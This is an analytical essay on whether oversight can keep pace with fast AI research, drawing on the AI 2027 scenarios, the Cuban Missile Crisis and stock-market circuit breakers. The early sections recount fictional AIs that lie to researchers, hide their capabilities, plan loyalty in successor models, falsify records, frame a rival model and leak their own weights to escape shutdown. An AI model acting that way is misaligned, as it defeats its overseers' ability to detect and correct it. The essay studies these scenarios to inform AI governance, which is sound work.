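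By December, Agent-5 is advising Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. Humans could probably still shut it down if they tried, so it avoids an open coup. Within a few months it will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who will feel unable to work without it.

### The vote to slow down

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. Agent-4 keeps running at first, but OpenBrain locks its copies' shared memory bank, so they have to send each other messages in English. Weaker AIs can read all of these messages. The alignment team uses these messages to find lies that Agent-4 has told, then trains a new lie detector on those lies.

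OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which makes its team of alignment experts about five times larger. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, saved at weekly intervals, about its earlier research. Each copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another when the researchers press them for details. The team discovers that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read an AI's thoughts and has been hiding this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

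The committee's first step was limited and easy to reverse, and it produced the proof the members had lacked when they voted. The whole investigation took place in October. OpenBrain could have taken the same step in September based on the memo alone, without first determining whether Agent-4 was misaligned.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read. It is still misaligned, but the researchers would quickly notice any serious plotting. It is also much slower at research, with a multiplier of 20. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4, which it distrusts, to help train Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for unassisted humans to keep up.

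The lower multiplier does not last long:

| When | OpenBrain's model | Multiplier | Window if the danger is one year of research away |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 7.3 days |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | 5.2 days |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | 18 days |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About 70 | 5.2 days |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 1.8 days |

The January figure is an estimate based on a footnote that puts Safer-2 roughly level with the October version of Agent-4. Even in November, a committee that needed 30 days would be too late to prevent a danger one year of research away. The slowdown helps mainly because people can see what Safer-1 is thinking. They can notice a problem almost as soon as it arises, which shortens the first step of any decision, and they can tell whether a fix has worked. The alignment team uses this visibility to try many training methods,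 and by January it has built Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned.

### The lead as a budget of decision time

Agent-4 keeps working while the committee deliberates, so the deliberation uses up none of OpenBrain's two-month lead. But each day gives a possibly hostile AI another 50 to 70 days' worth of research. Stopping all research from the leak to the vote would have prevented this, but it would have used up at most 30 days, or half the lead, and about a quarter of the lead if the vote took place by 17 October.

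The safety team's September proposal to go back to Agent-3 would have given up less of OpenBrain's lead than a complete halt. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 25 with Agent-3 in August. AI 2027 does not give DeepCent's multiplier for October, but it was 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If DeepCent stayed two months behind on the same path, it would have reached 25 in October. OpenBrain could therefore have used Agent-3 for several weeks and kept most of its lead, until DeepCent developed something like Agent-4. Nobody in the story makes this calculation, and the executives speak as though any slowdown would sacrifice the lead.

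A longer slowdown uses up OpenBrain's two-month lead. Safer-1 multiplies the speed of research by 20, about the same as OpenBrain's multiplier at the start of August, so switching to it sets the company back by more than two months. By December, OpenBrain's and DeepCent's models are about equally capable. Measured by when Safer-2 catches up with the October version of Agent-4, the slowdown delays OpenBrain by three months, one month more than its lead.

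The government makes up the difference in other ways. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent's progress by about a quarter in December and by 40% in February. With these advantages, OpenBrain regains a small lead, and by February its multiplier is 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent.

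A treaty could have given both sides more time. In December, China wants a mutual slowdown, and both countries have been developing ways to check that the other is complying. Neither wants to appear to give in, and neither fully trusts the checks, so they reach no agreement. In February, Safer-3 presents the President with several strategies, including a deal with China that would allow a more careful pace. It warns that it cannot rule out losing control of its successors and that more time would reduce the risk, but he chooses to race.

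By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more capable than the best humans in every field. Some people beg for more time to make sure it is aligned. The tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them, and the researchers know they could not detect a mistake until it was too late. DeepCent is close behind, however, and in the scenario's words "there is no more time". Safer-4 turns out to be aligned in this ending. The shortage of time is real by April, but it results from the decisions in December and February to reject a slower pace.

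The same shortage of time comes up again in September 2028, when the Vice President is running for President. His opponent says that Congress should control the AIs instead of an unelected committee, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be "much too slow". The story does not test this claim, which comes from a candidate whose allies sit on the committee. Congress may well be too slow to decide on each new model, but it could have used the 11 months since the committee's first vote to write standing rules for the committee to follow.

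The committee also becomes slower, but AI 2027 does not present this as a problem. From November 2027, the committee has 10 to 20 members, and all of them must approve any change to the Spec. When the members want a safeguard badly enough, they accept the delay it causes.

### Why the vote to continue goes wrong

Kokotajlo and his co-authors decided how each vote would go, so the two endings show which outcomes they found believable in the same circumstances but cannot prove what a real committee would do. Since a good decision was possible at a multiplier of 50 to 70, speed does not make failure inevitable. It could still make failure more likely, as could three other features of the story.

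The evidence is weak when the committee votes. The probes give false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably catch a scheming AI, not whether Agent-4 is one. A sensible person could have voted to continue on this evidence if the only alternative was to stop using Agent-4 entirely. But the slowdown ending shows that better evidence was available within weeks. OpenBrain had too few experts, and it had allowed the copies of Agent-4 to communicate in a form that nobody else could read. Both problems existed before September, when there was more time to deal with them.

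The two-month lead probably matters most at the September meetings. The company's leaders are open to a pause then, and the story gives only two reasons why they reject it: the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is close behind. Without a close rival, they might well have waited for the tests. The lead is a poorer explanation for the President's refusal to stop in November, when it has grown to three months and China is offering to stop too.

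That refusal suggests that the leaders' own wishes are a large part of the problem. They want to win, so they accept whatever lets them continue. When the quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, they do not ask whether Agent-4 has changed or has only learned to hide its intentions. A committee with a year to deliberate might have accepted the same fixes, because more time helps only if the members use it to look for evidence that they might be wrong.

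The main reason to blame speed is that it removes the chance to correct a mistake. At OpenBrain's early 2026 multiplier of 1.5, the 19 years of human research between an AI like Agent-4 and one like Agent-5 would take almost 13 years. A committee that wrongly trusted Agent-4 would then have time to bring in outside experts, change its membership and vote again. In the race ending, Agent-5 is in use within 60 days. After that, the members can still meet, but Agent-5 decides what evidence reaches them. The safety team lacks time for a second look. A footnote describes it as facing "an increasingly superior adversary" from the moment it loses the vote.

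Faster research also means that each day of a pause gives up more progress. OpenBrain is two months ahead in both August and October, but those two months represent much more progress in October. If the multiplier rises smoothly between the story's figures, the research that separates the companies would take unaided humans less than three years in August and between seven and eight years in October. The executives' fear of losing the lead is therefore more reasonable than it would be at a slower pace, when two months might mean only a slightly better product.

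Agent-4's research speed also makes proof harder to gather while it is still running. A careful investigation might take two months, during which Agent-4 would do more than 11 years' worth of research at a multiplier of 70, some of it aimed at avoiding detection. A committee that insists on proof before restricting the AI may therefore never get it. In the slowdown ending, the investigators restrict Agent-4 first and then need only a few weeks, but they can begin only because the committee has already voted to slow down.

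The Committee therefore votes badly because of the weak evidence, the rival and the leaders' wishes, and research is moving so fast that one bad vote is enough to lose control. In the scenario, better-informed or more cautious members could have avoided the disaster without slowing research beforehand, but they would have had to make the right decision the first time. They would not have had to if research had been moving at 1.5 times its normal pace.

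### If Agent-4 fights back

The slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 doing very little to save itself. Locking the shared memory would take planning and testing, and Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it is well placed to notice the preparations. The committee would have to prepare and act before Agent-4 found out, and AI 2027 does not explain how the committee manages this.

The AI Futures Project explores the problem in its 2026 scenario, reasoning that a model as capable as Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight". In this version, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. Agent-4 foresees that the company may shut it down and plans for this. When researchers circulate the memo at the end of September, Agent-4 prepares to escape by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model. The theft succeeds in early October, and nobody at OpenBrain notices.

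After the leak on 10 October, OpenBrain locks the shared memory, as in the slowdown ending. The President also orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment under Department of Energy supervision. In one week, the two AIs design and run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. The AIs' speed therefore also helps the overseers, who can gather evidence sooner.

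The results are still unclear, because Agent-4 has already altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The government's experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The White House considers this enough and orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy, even though this may mean losing the race to China. By the standards of the first two endings, this is a good decision on weak evidence. But it comes 17 to 31 days after the memo, and the copy that went to China had left within about 15 days. On 5 November, Agent-4 arranges for its weights, the files needed to run it, to appear all over the internet.

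The decision comes too late here because Agent-4 can escape using its control of the security system, which OpenBrain gave it before anyone became suspicious. This differs from the argument about time, since Agent-4 does not need years of new research to escape. An AI with the same access and abilities could let the thieves in just as quickly at a much lower multiplier. Faster deliberation would have helped only if the order had come within days of the memo, whereas keeping Agent-4 away from cybersecurity would have helped however long the White House took.

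This scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent government than *AI 2027* does, and the country has another leading model to fall back on. Both make it easier to give up Agent-4. A government with only one leading model might have hesitated longer over the same test results.

### What the authors make of the slowdown

*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending. The authors wrote it by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control, starting from the same point in October. They prefer the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but do not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending.

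On AXRP, Lifland said that the team tried for a while to write a safer ending, one that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics believable. He said that humanity "barely got by" in the published ending, where OpenBrain has only a few months to test its improvements and its researchers are never very confident that these have worked.

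The slowdown therefore succeeds only because the committee votes correctly and the scenario assumes that researchers can solve alignment in the time the vote gives them. Lifland agreed with the podcast's host that the ending tries to predict what governments would do but is somewhat wishful about the technical problem. OpenBrain goes from a dangerous model to an aligned one of similar ability in about three months. If that had taken a year, DeepCent would have overtaken it long before the work was finished, and the committee would have faced the October choice again with no lead left.

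*AI 2040*, the team's later plan, is meant to remove the second condition by allowing much more time. According to Axios, it would slow research, require AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, the President concentrates power by merging the leading American companies into one to stay ahead of China for a few more months.

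## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the thought experiment of a century in a decade

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how real decision-makers behaved when time was short, whereas the votes in *AI 2027* are fictional. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Tape recordings, minutes and memoirs show how their views changed from day to day. The crisis is also an important example in a broader version of the argument about time, which covers all technology, not just AI research.

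### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had all happened by 1935. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI is likely to cause a similar speed-up, producing a century's worth of new technology in less than a decade.

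Their arithmetic divides every duration by ten. The last column below divides by 50, which is OpenBrain's multiplier in September 2027:

| | Actual time | Ten times faster | 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| Manhattan Project, from launch to Hiroshima | 3 years | 3.6 months | 22 days |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 31 hours | 6 hours |
| A person's waking day | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

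The last column is only a rough guide to the scenario, because the thought experiment speeds up wars and treaties as well as algorithms.

If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger is that technology would speed up while people and institutions kept their usual pace. The effect would be the same as if the century had lasted its full length but everyone had been awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that it must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. At a multiplier of 50, two years' worth of research would be done during a 15-day notice period.

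The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related remark in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that organisations run by humans are confined to human timescales. Bostrom was explaining why better organisation alone could not produce a sudden leap in intelligence, and was not discussing oversight. But according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, Bostrom also distinguishes takeoffs that last decades or centuries, months or years, and minutes to days, and the speed affects which responses are feasible. Organisations also contain machines, some of which can act without waiting for a meeting, such as the systems that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges.

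MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They expect it to be uneven, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. This unevenness matters for the premise that danger grows with research time. By 1962 the Soviet Union already had the missiles it sent to Cuba but still had to ship and install them, so ten times as much missile research would not have made them ready ten times sooner. The thought experiment therefore requires faster building as well as faster research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that AI would speed up both.

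### From the photographs to the blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on Sunday 14 October. According to a CIA account in the National Security Archive, copies of the film reached the analysts just before 10:00 on Monday, and by 16:00 they were almost certain they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. The news reached McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, at about 21:00. Bundy let Kennedy sleep. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* quotes his judgment that "a quiet evening and a night of sleep" would best prepare the President.

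Bundy told the President about the missiles at 8:45 on Tuesday, and the advisers met at 11:45. The JFK Library (1996) transcript shows that the discussion soon turned to an air strike. Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered a slower alternative, which was to consult allies and put pressure on Cuba and the Soviet Union. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, since the Soviets might launch the ones that survived. By the end of the meeting, Kennedy was saying "we're going to take out these" missiles. He left open whether to bomb other targets too and whether to invade.

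Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* transcribes a second discussion that same evening, at which the CIA estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks. McNamara then described a middle course between diplomacy and attack, a blockade in which the United States would watch Cuba openly and stop further weapons from arriving by sea.

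This idea took two more days to win a majority. *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), a memoir by the President's brother Robert, who was Attorney General, says that most of the group favoured a blockade by Thursday night. When they went to the White House to recommend it, the President's questions unsettled them again, and some switched from supporting an air attack to supporting no action at all during the meeting. He sent them back to work. On Friday they split into groups, wrote rival plans and criticised each other's drafts.

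Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday afternoon. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show that Bundy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, still supported an air strike. Kennedy ordered preparations for one in case the blockade failed. He announced the blockade on Monday 22 October, and it took effect at 10:00 on Wednesday. On Sunday 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

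Measured from the film's arrival, the decision time was nine days:

| Step | What happened | Calendar time | Research time at a multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Analysts identify the missiles | 6 hours | 12.5 days |
| Report | The news reaches the President | 17 hours | 35 days |
| Convene | The advisers gather | 3 hours | 6 days |
| Decide | The President chooses a blockade | 4 days 5 hours | 211 days |
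| Enforce | The blockade takes effect | 3 days 17 hours | 185 days |
| Total | | 9 days | 450 days |

The total would be much longer if it were counted from the first reports of missiles. Robert Kennedy wrote that agents in Cuba sent accurate reports in September, but these arrived among many false ones, and nobody passed them to the President. The CIA also told the Saturday meeting that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly to avoid provoking the new Soviet air defences. Max Holland (2005) calls this interval the “photo gap” in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*.

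A tenfold speed-up might have done the most harm during the photo gap. The CIA thought the missiles had been arriving since about early September. If the Soviets had shipped and installed them ten times faster, while clouds and caution kept the planes away for the same 46 days, the first photographs would probably have shown finished sites, and thinking faster on Tuesday would not have made up for the delay.

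### Convening and changing one's mind

The President's advisers took three hours to gather and more than four days to settle on a policy. Better communications or a standing committee could have saved part of the three hours, but that was about 1% of the decision time. Most of the delay before the meeting came from Bundy's choice to wait 12 hours rather than wake the President. In a crisis that lasted only 31 hours, that wait would have taken up more than a third of the time.

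The longer delay was useful because the first answer changed. Robert Kennedy believed that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a quite different course, "filled with far greater risks". His brother, the President, similarly doubted that he would have chosen "as prudently" if he had had to act on the Wednesday, as he said two months after the crisis in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962).

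Both men were defending a decision that had turned out well, so their word alone would be weak evidence. The recording of Tuesday's meeting is stronger evidence, because it shows the President leaning towards an air strike before he knew how the crisis would end. With a one-day deadline, he could still have chosen the blockade, which McNamara had already described that evening. But he would have had to choose it before most of his advisers supported it and before anyone had worked out how to carry it out.

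Congressional leaders provide a rough comparison group. They learned of the missiles on Monday 22 October, shortly before the President's broadcast, and many called for an attack or an invasion. The President thought they were reacting as his advisers had on the first day, and that five more days would probably have changed their minds. But they differed from his advisers in other ways, and the Joint Chiefs still wanted to attack after the extra days.

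During those days, the advisers learned new facts that affected the decision. McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs considered a strike on the missile bases alone impractical, and that any attack would have to cover every military target in Cuba. By Saturday he estimated that such an attack would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. The advisers also needed time to argue. According to Robert Kennedy, they spent more of the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other matter.

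At ten times the speed, the CIA's two-week estimate would have been about 34 hours. Advisers still thinking at the normal pace would have reached that limit early on Thursday morning, most of a day before a majority supported the blockade. This is the crisis's strongest support for the argument about time, because the group could have met before the deadline but might not have changed its mind by then.

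Robert Kennedy thought that secrecy mattered as well as time, because it let people argue and change sides in private. When MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him on the 24-hour deadline, they leave out the start of his sentence, "If our deliberations had been publicized". The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is created after a leak and doesn't have the protection of secrecy.

Robert Kennedy also wrote that "more than time is necessary", and gave the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, as his example. The President had been in office for nearly three months before the invasion, and almost all his advisers supported it. In 1962 his advisers disagreed openly, and he stayed away from some meetings so that they would not just tell him what he wanted to hear. A committee that decides slowly but whose members all want to continue is more like the President's advisers in 1961 than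 in 1962.

### How well the comparison fits

The decision window in the race ending stays open for at least three months, so a body as quick as Kennedy's could have gone through its whole nine-day process several times. If the danger is instead one year of research away, nine days is quick enough only up to a research speed multiplier of about 40, at which a year of research takes about nine days. OpenBrain passes that multiplier between August and September 2027.

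Kennedy's advisers, however, could see their deadline, because they could count missiles in photographs and estimate when the sites would be ready. The estimate fell from two weeks on Tuesday to one week after Wednesday's photographs, and by Saturday the CIA considered 16 missiles operational. McNamara had set the condition that any air strike come before the missiles were operational, so that condition could no longer be met when the President made his decision, but the blockade could still work. Each possible response to a crisis can have its own deadline, and the deadline for the most obvious response may pass first.

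Nobody in *AI 2027* has anything like those photographs. The committee does not know how long it has to decide, so it may rush when it has time to spare, or wait too long.

In 1962 the President could also decide alone after hearing a divided group, whereas the Oversight Committee needs a majority of its ten members. Kennedy's ordinary business moved far more slowly. In the same television interview, he complained that it had taken "many weeks" to answer a Soviet note from the Vienna summit, because the State Department had to agree on the text with the British, the French and the Germans. A decision about AI that required several governments to agree might be closer in speed to that reply than to the decisions of the missile crisis.

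The most important difference is the speed of the other side. Khrushchev had advisers to consult and ships that took days to cross the Atlantic, and Kennedy chose the blockade partly to give him time to reconsider. Waiting was risky because work on the missile sites continued, and Kennedy expected about 50 operational missiles by mid-December. But the Soviets gained only a few missiles a day, while Agent-4 gains weeks of research time every day and can use some of it against its overseers.

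The President's reasons for choosing the blockade still apply to a faster opponent. He said it started at "a minimum place" and left room for stronger measures if it failed. In the slowdown ending, locking Agent-4's shared memory has the same advantage. A limited first step can shorten a decision, because people need less certainty before taking it than before taking one they could not reverse.

### AI advice and early preparation

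*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools that help people decide well by checking claims, forecasting events, advising on policy and keeping politicians informed. In 1962 such tools might have shortened the six hours of photo analysis and produced Friday's rival plans in minutes. The President might also have learned on the first day how many missiles an air strike would miss.

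Whether AI can help people change their minds faster is less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This shows that AI can quickly change some firmly held beliefs, but the experiment involved individuals with false beliefs about facts, not a group of officials weighing a surprise attack against the risk of nuclear war. An AI that can persuade people so quickly could also persuade them of something false.

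MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge several limits. Some dangers will arrive before the AI that could help with them. In 2025, British and American civil servants who handled sensitive work could not easily use the best models. Politicians may follow only the advice they already like. An AI adviser could also flatter the person it advises, recreating the problem Robert Kennedy saw among human advisers. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the dangerous AI, Agent-5, advises the same officials who would have to shut it down. Faster advice helps oversight only if the overseers have some independent reason to trust it.

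Their other main remedy is to do the slow work early, since new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger point for the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance may seem too small to justify a response.

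The missile crisis offers some support for preparing early. The President had publicly warned on 4 September against putting such missiles in Cuba, so his advisers spent little time debating whether to respond at all. The Organization of American States already had a charter under which its members could approve the blockade, and they did so unanimously the day after his speech. The committee of advisers, however, needed no preparation and had been meeting for six days before the President formally created it.

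Preparation works best for dangers that people can foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the coming century would have missed many of its main challenges. Rules made in advance can also cause delay, as the Food and Drug Administration's 15-day notice may have done.

They also consider slowing the explosion itself. A country with a large lead could use it to be cautious at the fastest stage, and mandatory safety tests could lower the peak speed, although such rules would probably need international agreement. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI takes over the research. This would spread the change over more years, but the early stages would arrive sooner, when institutions were less prepared.

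### A one-month pause and convention

Under a more specific proposal, the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

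The pause would stop frontier research while the delegates decided, which addresses the fourth step of the argument about time. Waiting periods at AI companies apply the same idea to individual models. A month is short enough for a country with a clear lead to accept. The delegates could also use better AI advice than is available today.

The days before the pause are harder to protect because research would continue. If the panel needed a week to declare the threshold crossed and the delegates needed another week to gather, those two weeks would allow 42 days' worth of research at a multiplier of 3, but 700 days' worth at a multiplier of 50. The proposal's author expects a takeoff that lasts months or years, and suggests that in a faster one the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold. The pause would then be a standing rule, but the panel would still have to agree that AI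 had crossed the threshold. If the panel acted too early, the month-long pause might end before most governments took the danger seriously.

The harm a pause would do to the leader depends on the size of its lead. A one-month pause would use up half of OpenBrain's lead, and rivals that stayed outside the convention could use the time to catch up or to steal the leader's models. The author thinks most rivals would gain more by joining. The United States might also refuse to pause if it expected to win, or ignore the treaties once it had won.

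A month may also be too short for such an agenda. Kennedy's group took more than four days to choose between a few responses to one threat, even though a single person made the final decision in secret. The convention would have to settle many unrelated questions among governments, largely in public. The author answers that delegates could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and could extend the convention if they needed more time. But they would have to decide on an extension before the month ran out, and the leading country would have the most to lose by agreeing to it.

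## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

The one-month pause would begin only after a panel of experts agreed that AI had crossed a threshold. Financial exchanges use automatic halts that need no agreement at the time. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs were acting in fractions of a second, far too fast for people to meet and agree on a halt. A Chicago exchange interrupted the fall with an automatic five-second pause.

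### The five-second pause

The pause applied to E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. They trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in the SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The main indices were already down more than 4% when the crash began:

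| New York time | E-mini futures |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought many of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
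| 14:45:28 | CME's system pauses trading |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 14:51 | The program finishes selling |

The mutual fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Kirilenko and co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved that day and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

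The last part of the fall was the fastest. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally 0.25 points, briefly widened to 6.5. CME's system then paused trading, as it does when a chain of stop orders would carry the price too far. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

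CME had chosen the limit and the length of the pause beforehand, so nobody had to meet. The exchange's computers detected the problem, applied the rule and paused trading without anyone having to report or discuss it first.

The five-second pause was ten times as long as the final drop, and long enough for buyers to place orders. The companies in the index had not suddenly become less valuable, so many people were willing to buy at the lower price once they could. The mutual fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 afterward, while the price was rising.

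According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. If news caused the fall, investors would have a good reason to pay less and would need longer to work out a new price.

The stock market had no equivalent safeguard. CME Group argued that the futures stopped falling at the pause while share prices continued their steep decline. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the SEC report also describes severe disorder in shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The comparison is imperfect because a single heavily traded contract attracts buyers more easily than thousands of separate stocks do.

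### New rules for shares

The regulators worked much more slowly. They released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and full findings after 147 days, and the advisory committee issued its recommendations after 288 days, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

In June 2010, the month after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of single-stock circuit breakers, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. These paused trading in a share after a sudden, large price move. The exchanges proposed a more refined system in April 2011 and began using it in April 2013. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made it permanent, almost nine years after the crash.

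This system puts a band around each share's recent price and blocks trades outside it. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked at the time of the study. The recent price was an average over the last five minutes. For large companies, the band normally extended 5% above and below that price, and it was twice as wide just after the market opened and just before it closed. If the best available price reached the edge of the band and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share stopped for at least five minutes.

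The rule therefore begins with a mild restriction and imposes a halt only if that fails. The restriction is usually enough, since more than 90% of the episodes in which a price reaches the edge of its band end within five seconds. Using some methods, SEC economists found that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings more than single-stock breakers had. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares. The SEC thought this could reflect faulty starting prices, which the exchanges later corrected.

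### Four attempts at a market-wide trigger

A separate rule halts the whole stock market when an index falls too far in a day. American exchanges created it after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 22.6% in a day. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how they have changed it since:

| Adopted | Smallest fall that causes a halt | Length of that halt | How it performed |
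|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then about 12% | 1 hour, cut to 30 minutes in 1996 | Never used |
| 1997 | 350 points on the Dow, then about 5.4% | 30 minutes | Halted trading in October 1997 after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10% on the Dow | 30 minutes or 1 hour, with no halt after 14:30 | Did not halt trading in the flash crash |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, with no halt from 15:25 | Did not halt trading in August 2015; halted it four times in March 2020 |

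The exchanges set the early limits in points, so each limit became a smaller percentage as share prices rose. The 1997 limit was out of date within months. The Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little sign that the market had needed a halt.

The 1998 rule had the opposite fault and did not halt trading during the flash crash. The Dow was down by about 9%, just short of the 10% limit. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that limit stopped applying at 14:30, two minutes before the mutual fund company's program began to sell.

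### August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, the new rules halted trading in hundreds of individual securities but did not halt the whole market. Share prices in Asia had fallen sharply overnight. When the American market opened at 9:30, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was already 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts on August 24. ICI, the trade association for investment funds, notes that some came within a minute of trading opening or reopening. Exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share, were especially affected. Gerig and Murphy found that trading paused at least once in 302 of the 1,569 funds.

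The rules exist to stop trading when prices swing, so the number of halts alone does not show that they did harm. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to be halted as those with the smallest. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they need prices for those shares to do so, and many had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which opens trading partly by hand on volatile days.

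The rules themselves also caused some halts. If a share's main exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it anyway, without a reliable new price. The share could then quickly hit a limit again. The bands also halved in width at 9:45, and the exchanges later showed that this change set off pauses unrelated to volatility.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index included some old prices. According to SEC staff, whose findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index took prices from each share's main exchange and used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the shares held by SPY had lost 8% at current prices, more than the 7% needed for a halt.

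The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) changed how halts end. A share now stays halted until its main exchange reopens it, however long that takes, unless a technical fault prevents the exchange from doing so. A commenter who supported the change hoped it would make the rules less likely to cause "confusion during volatile markets". The exchanges put the change into effect in November 2017, more than two years after the problem appeared.

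### March 2020

Trading first halted market-wide under the 2012 rules in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after one second.

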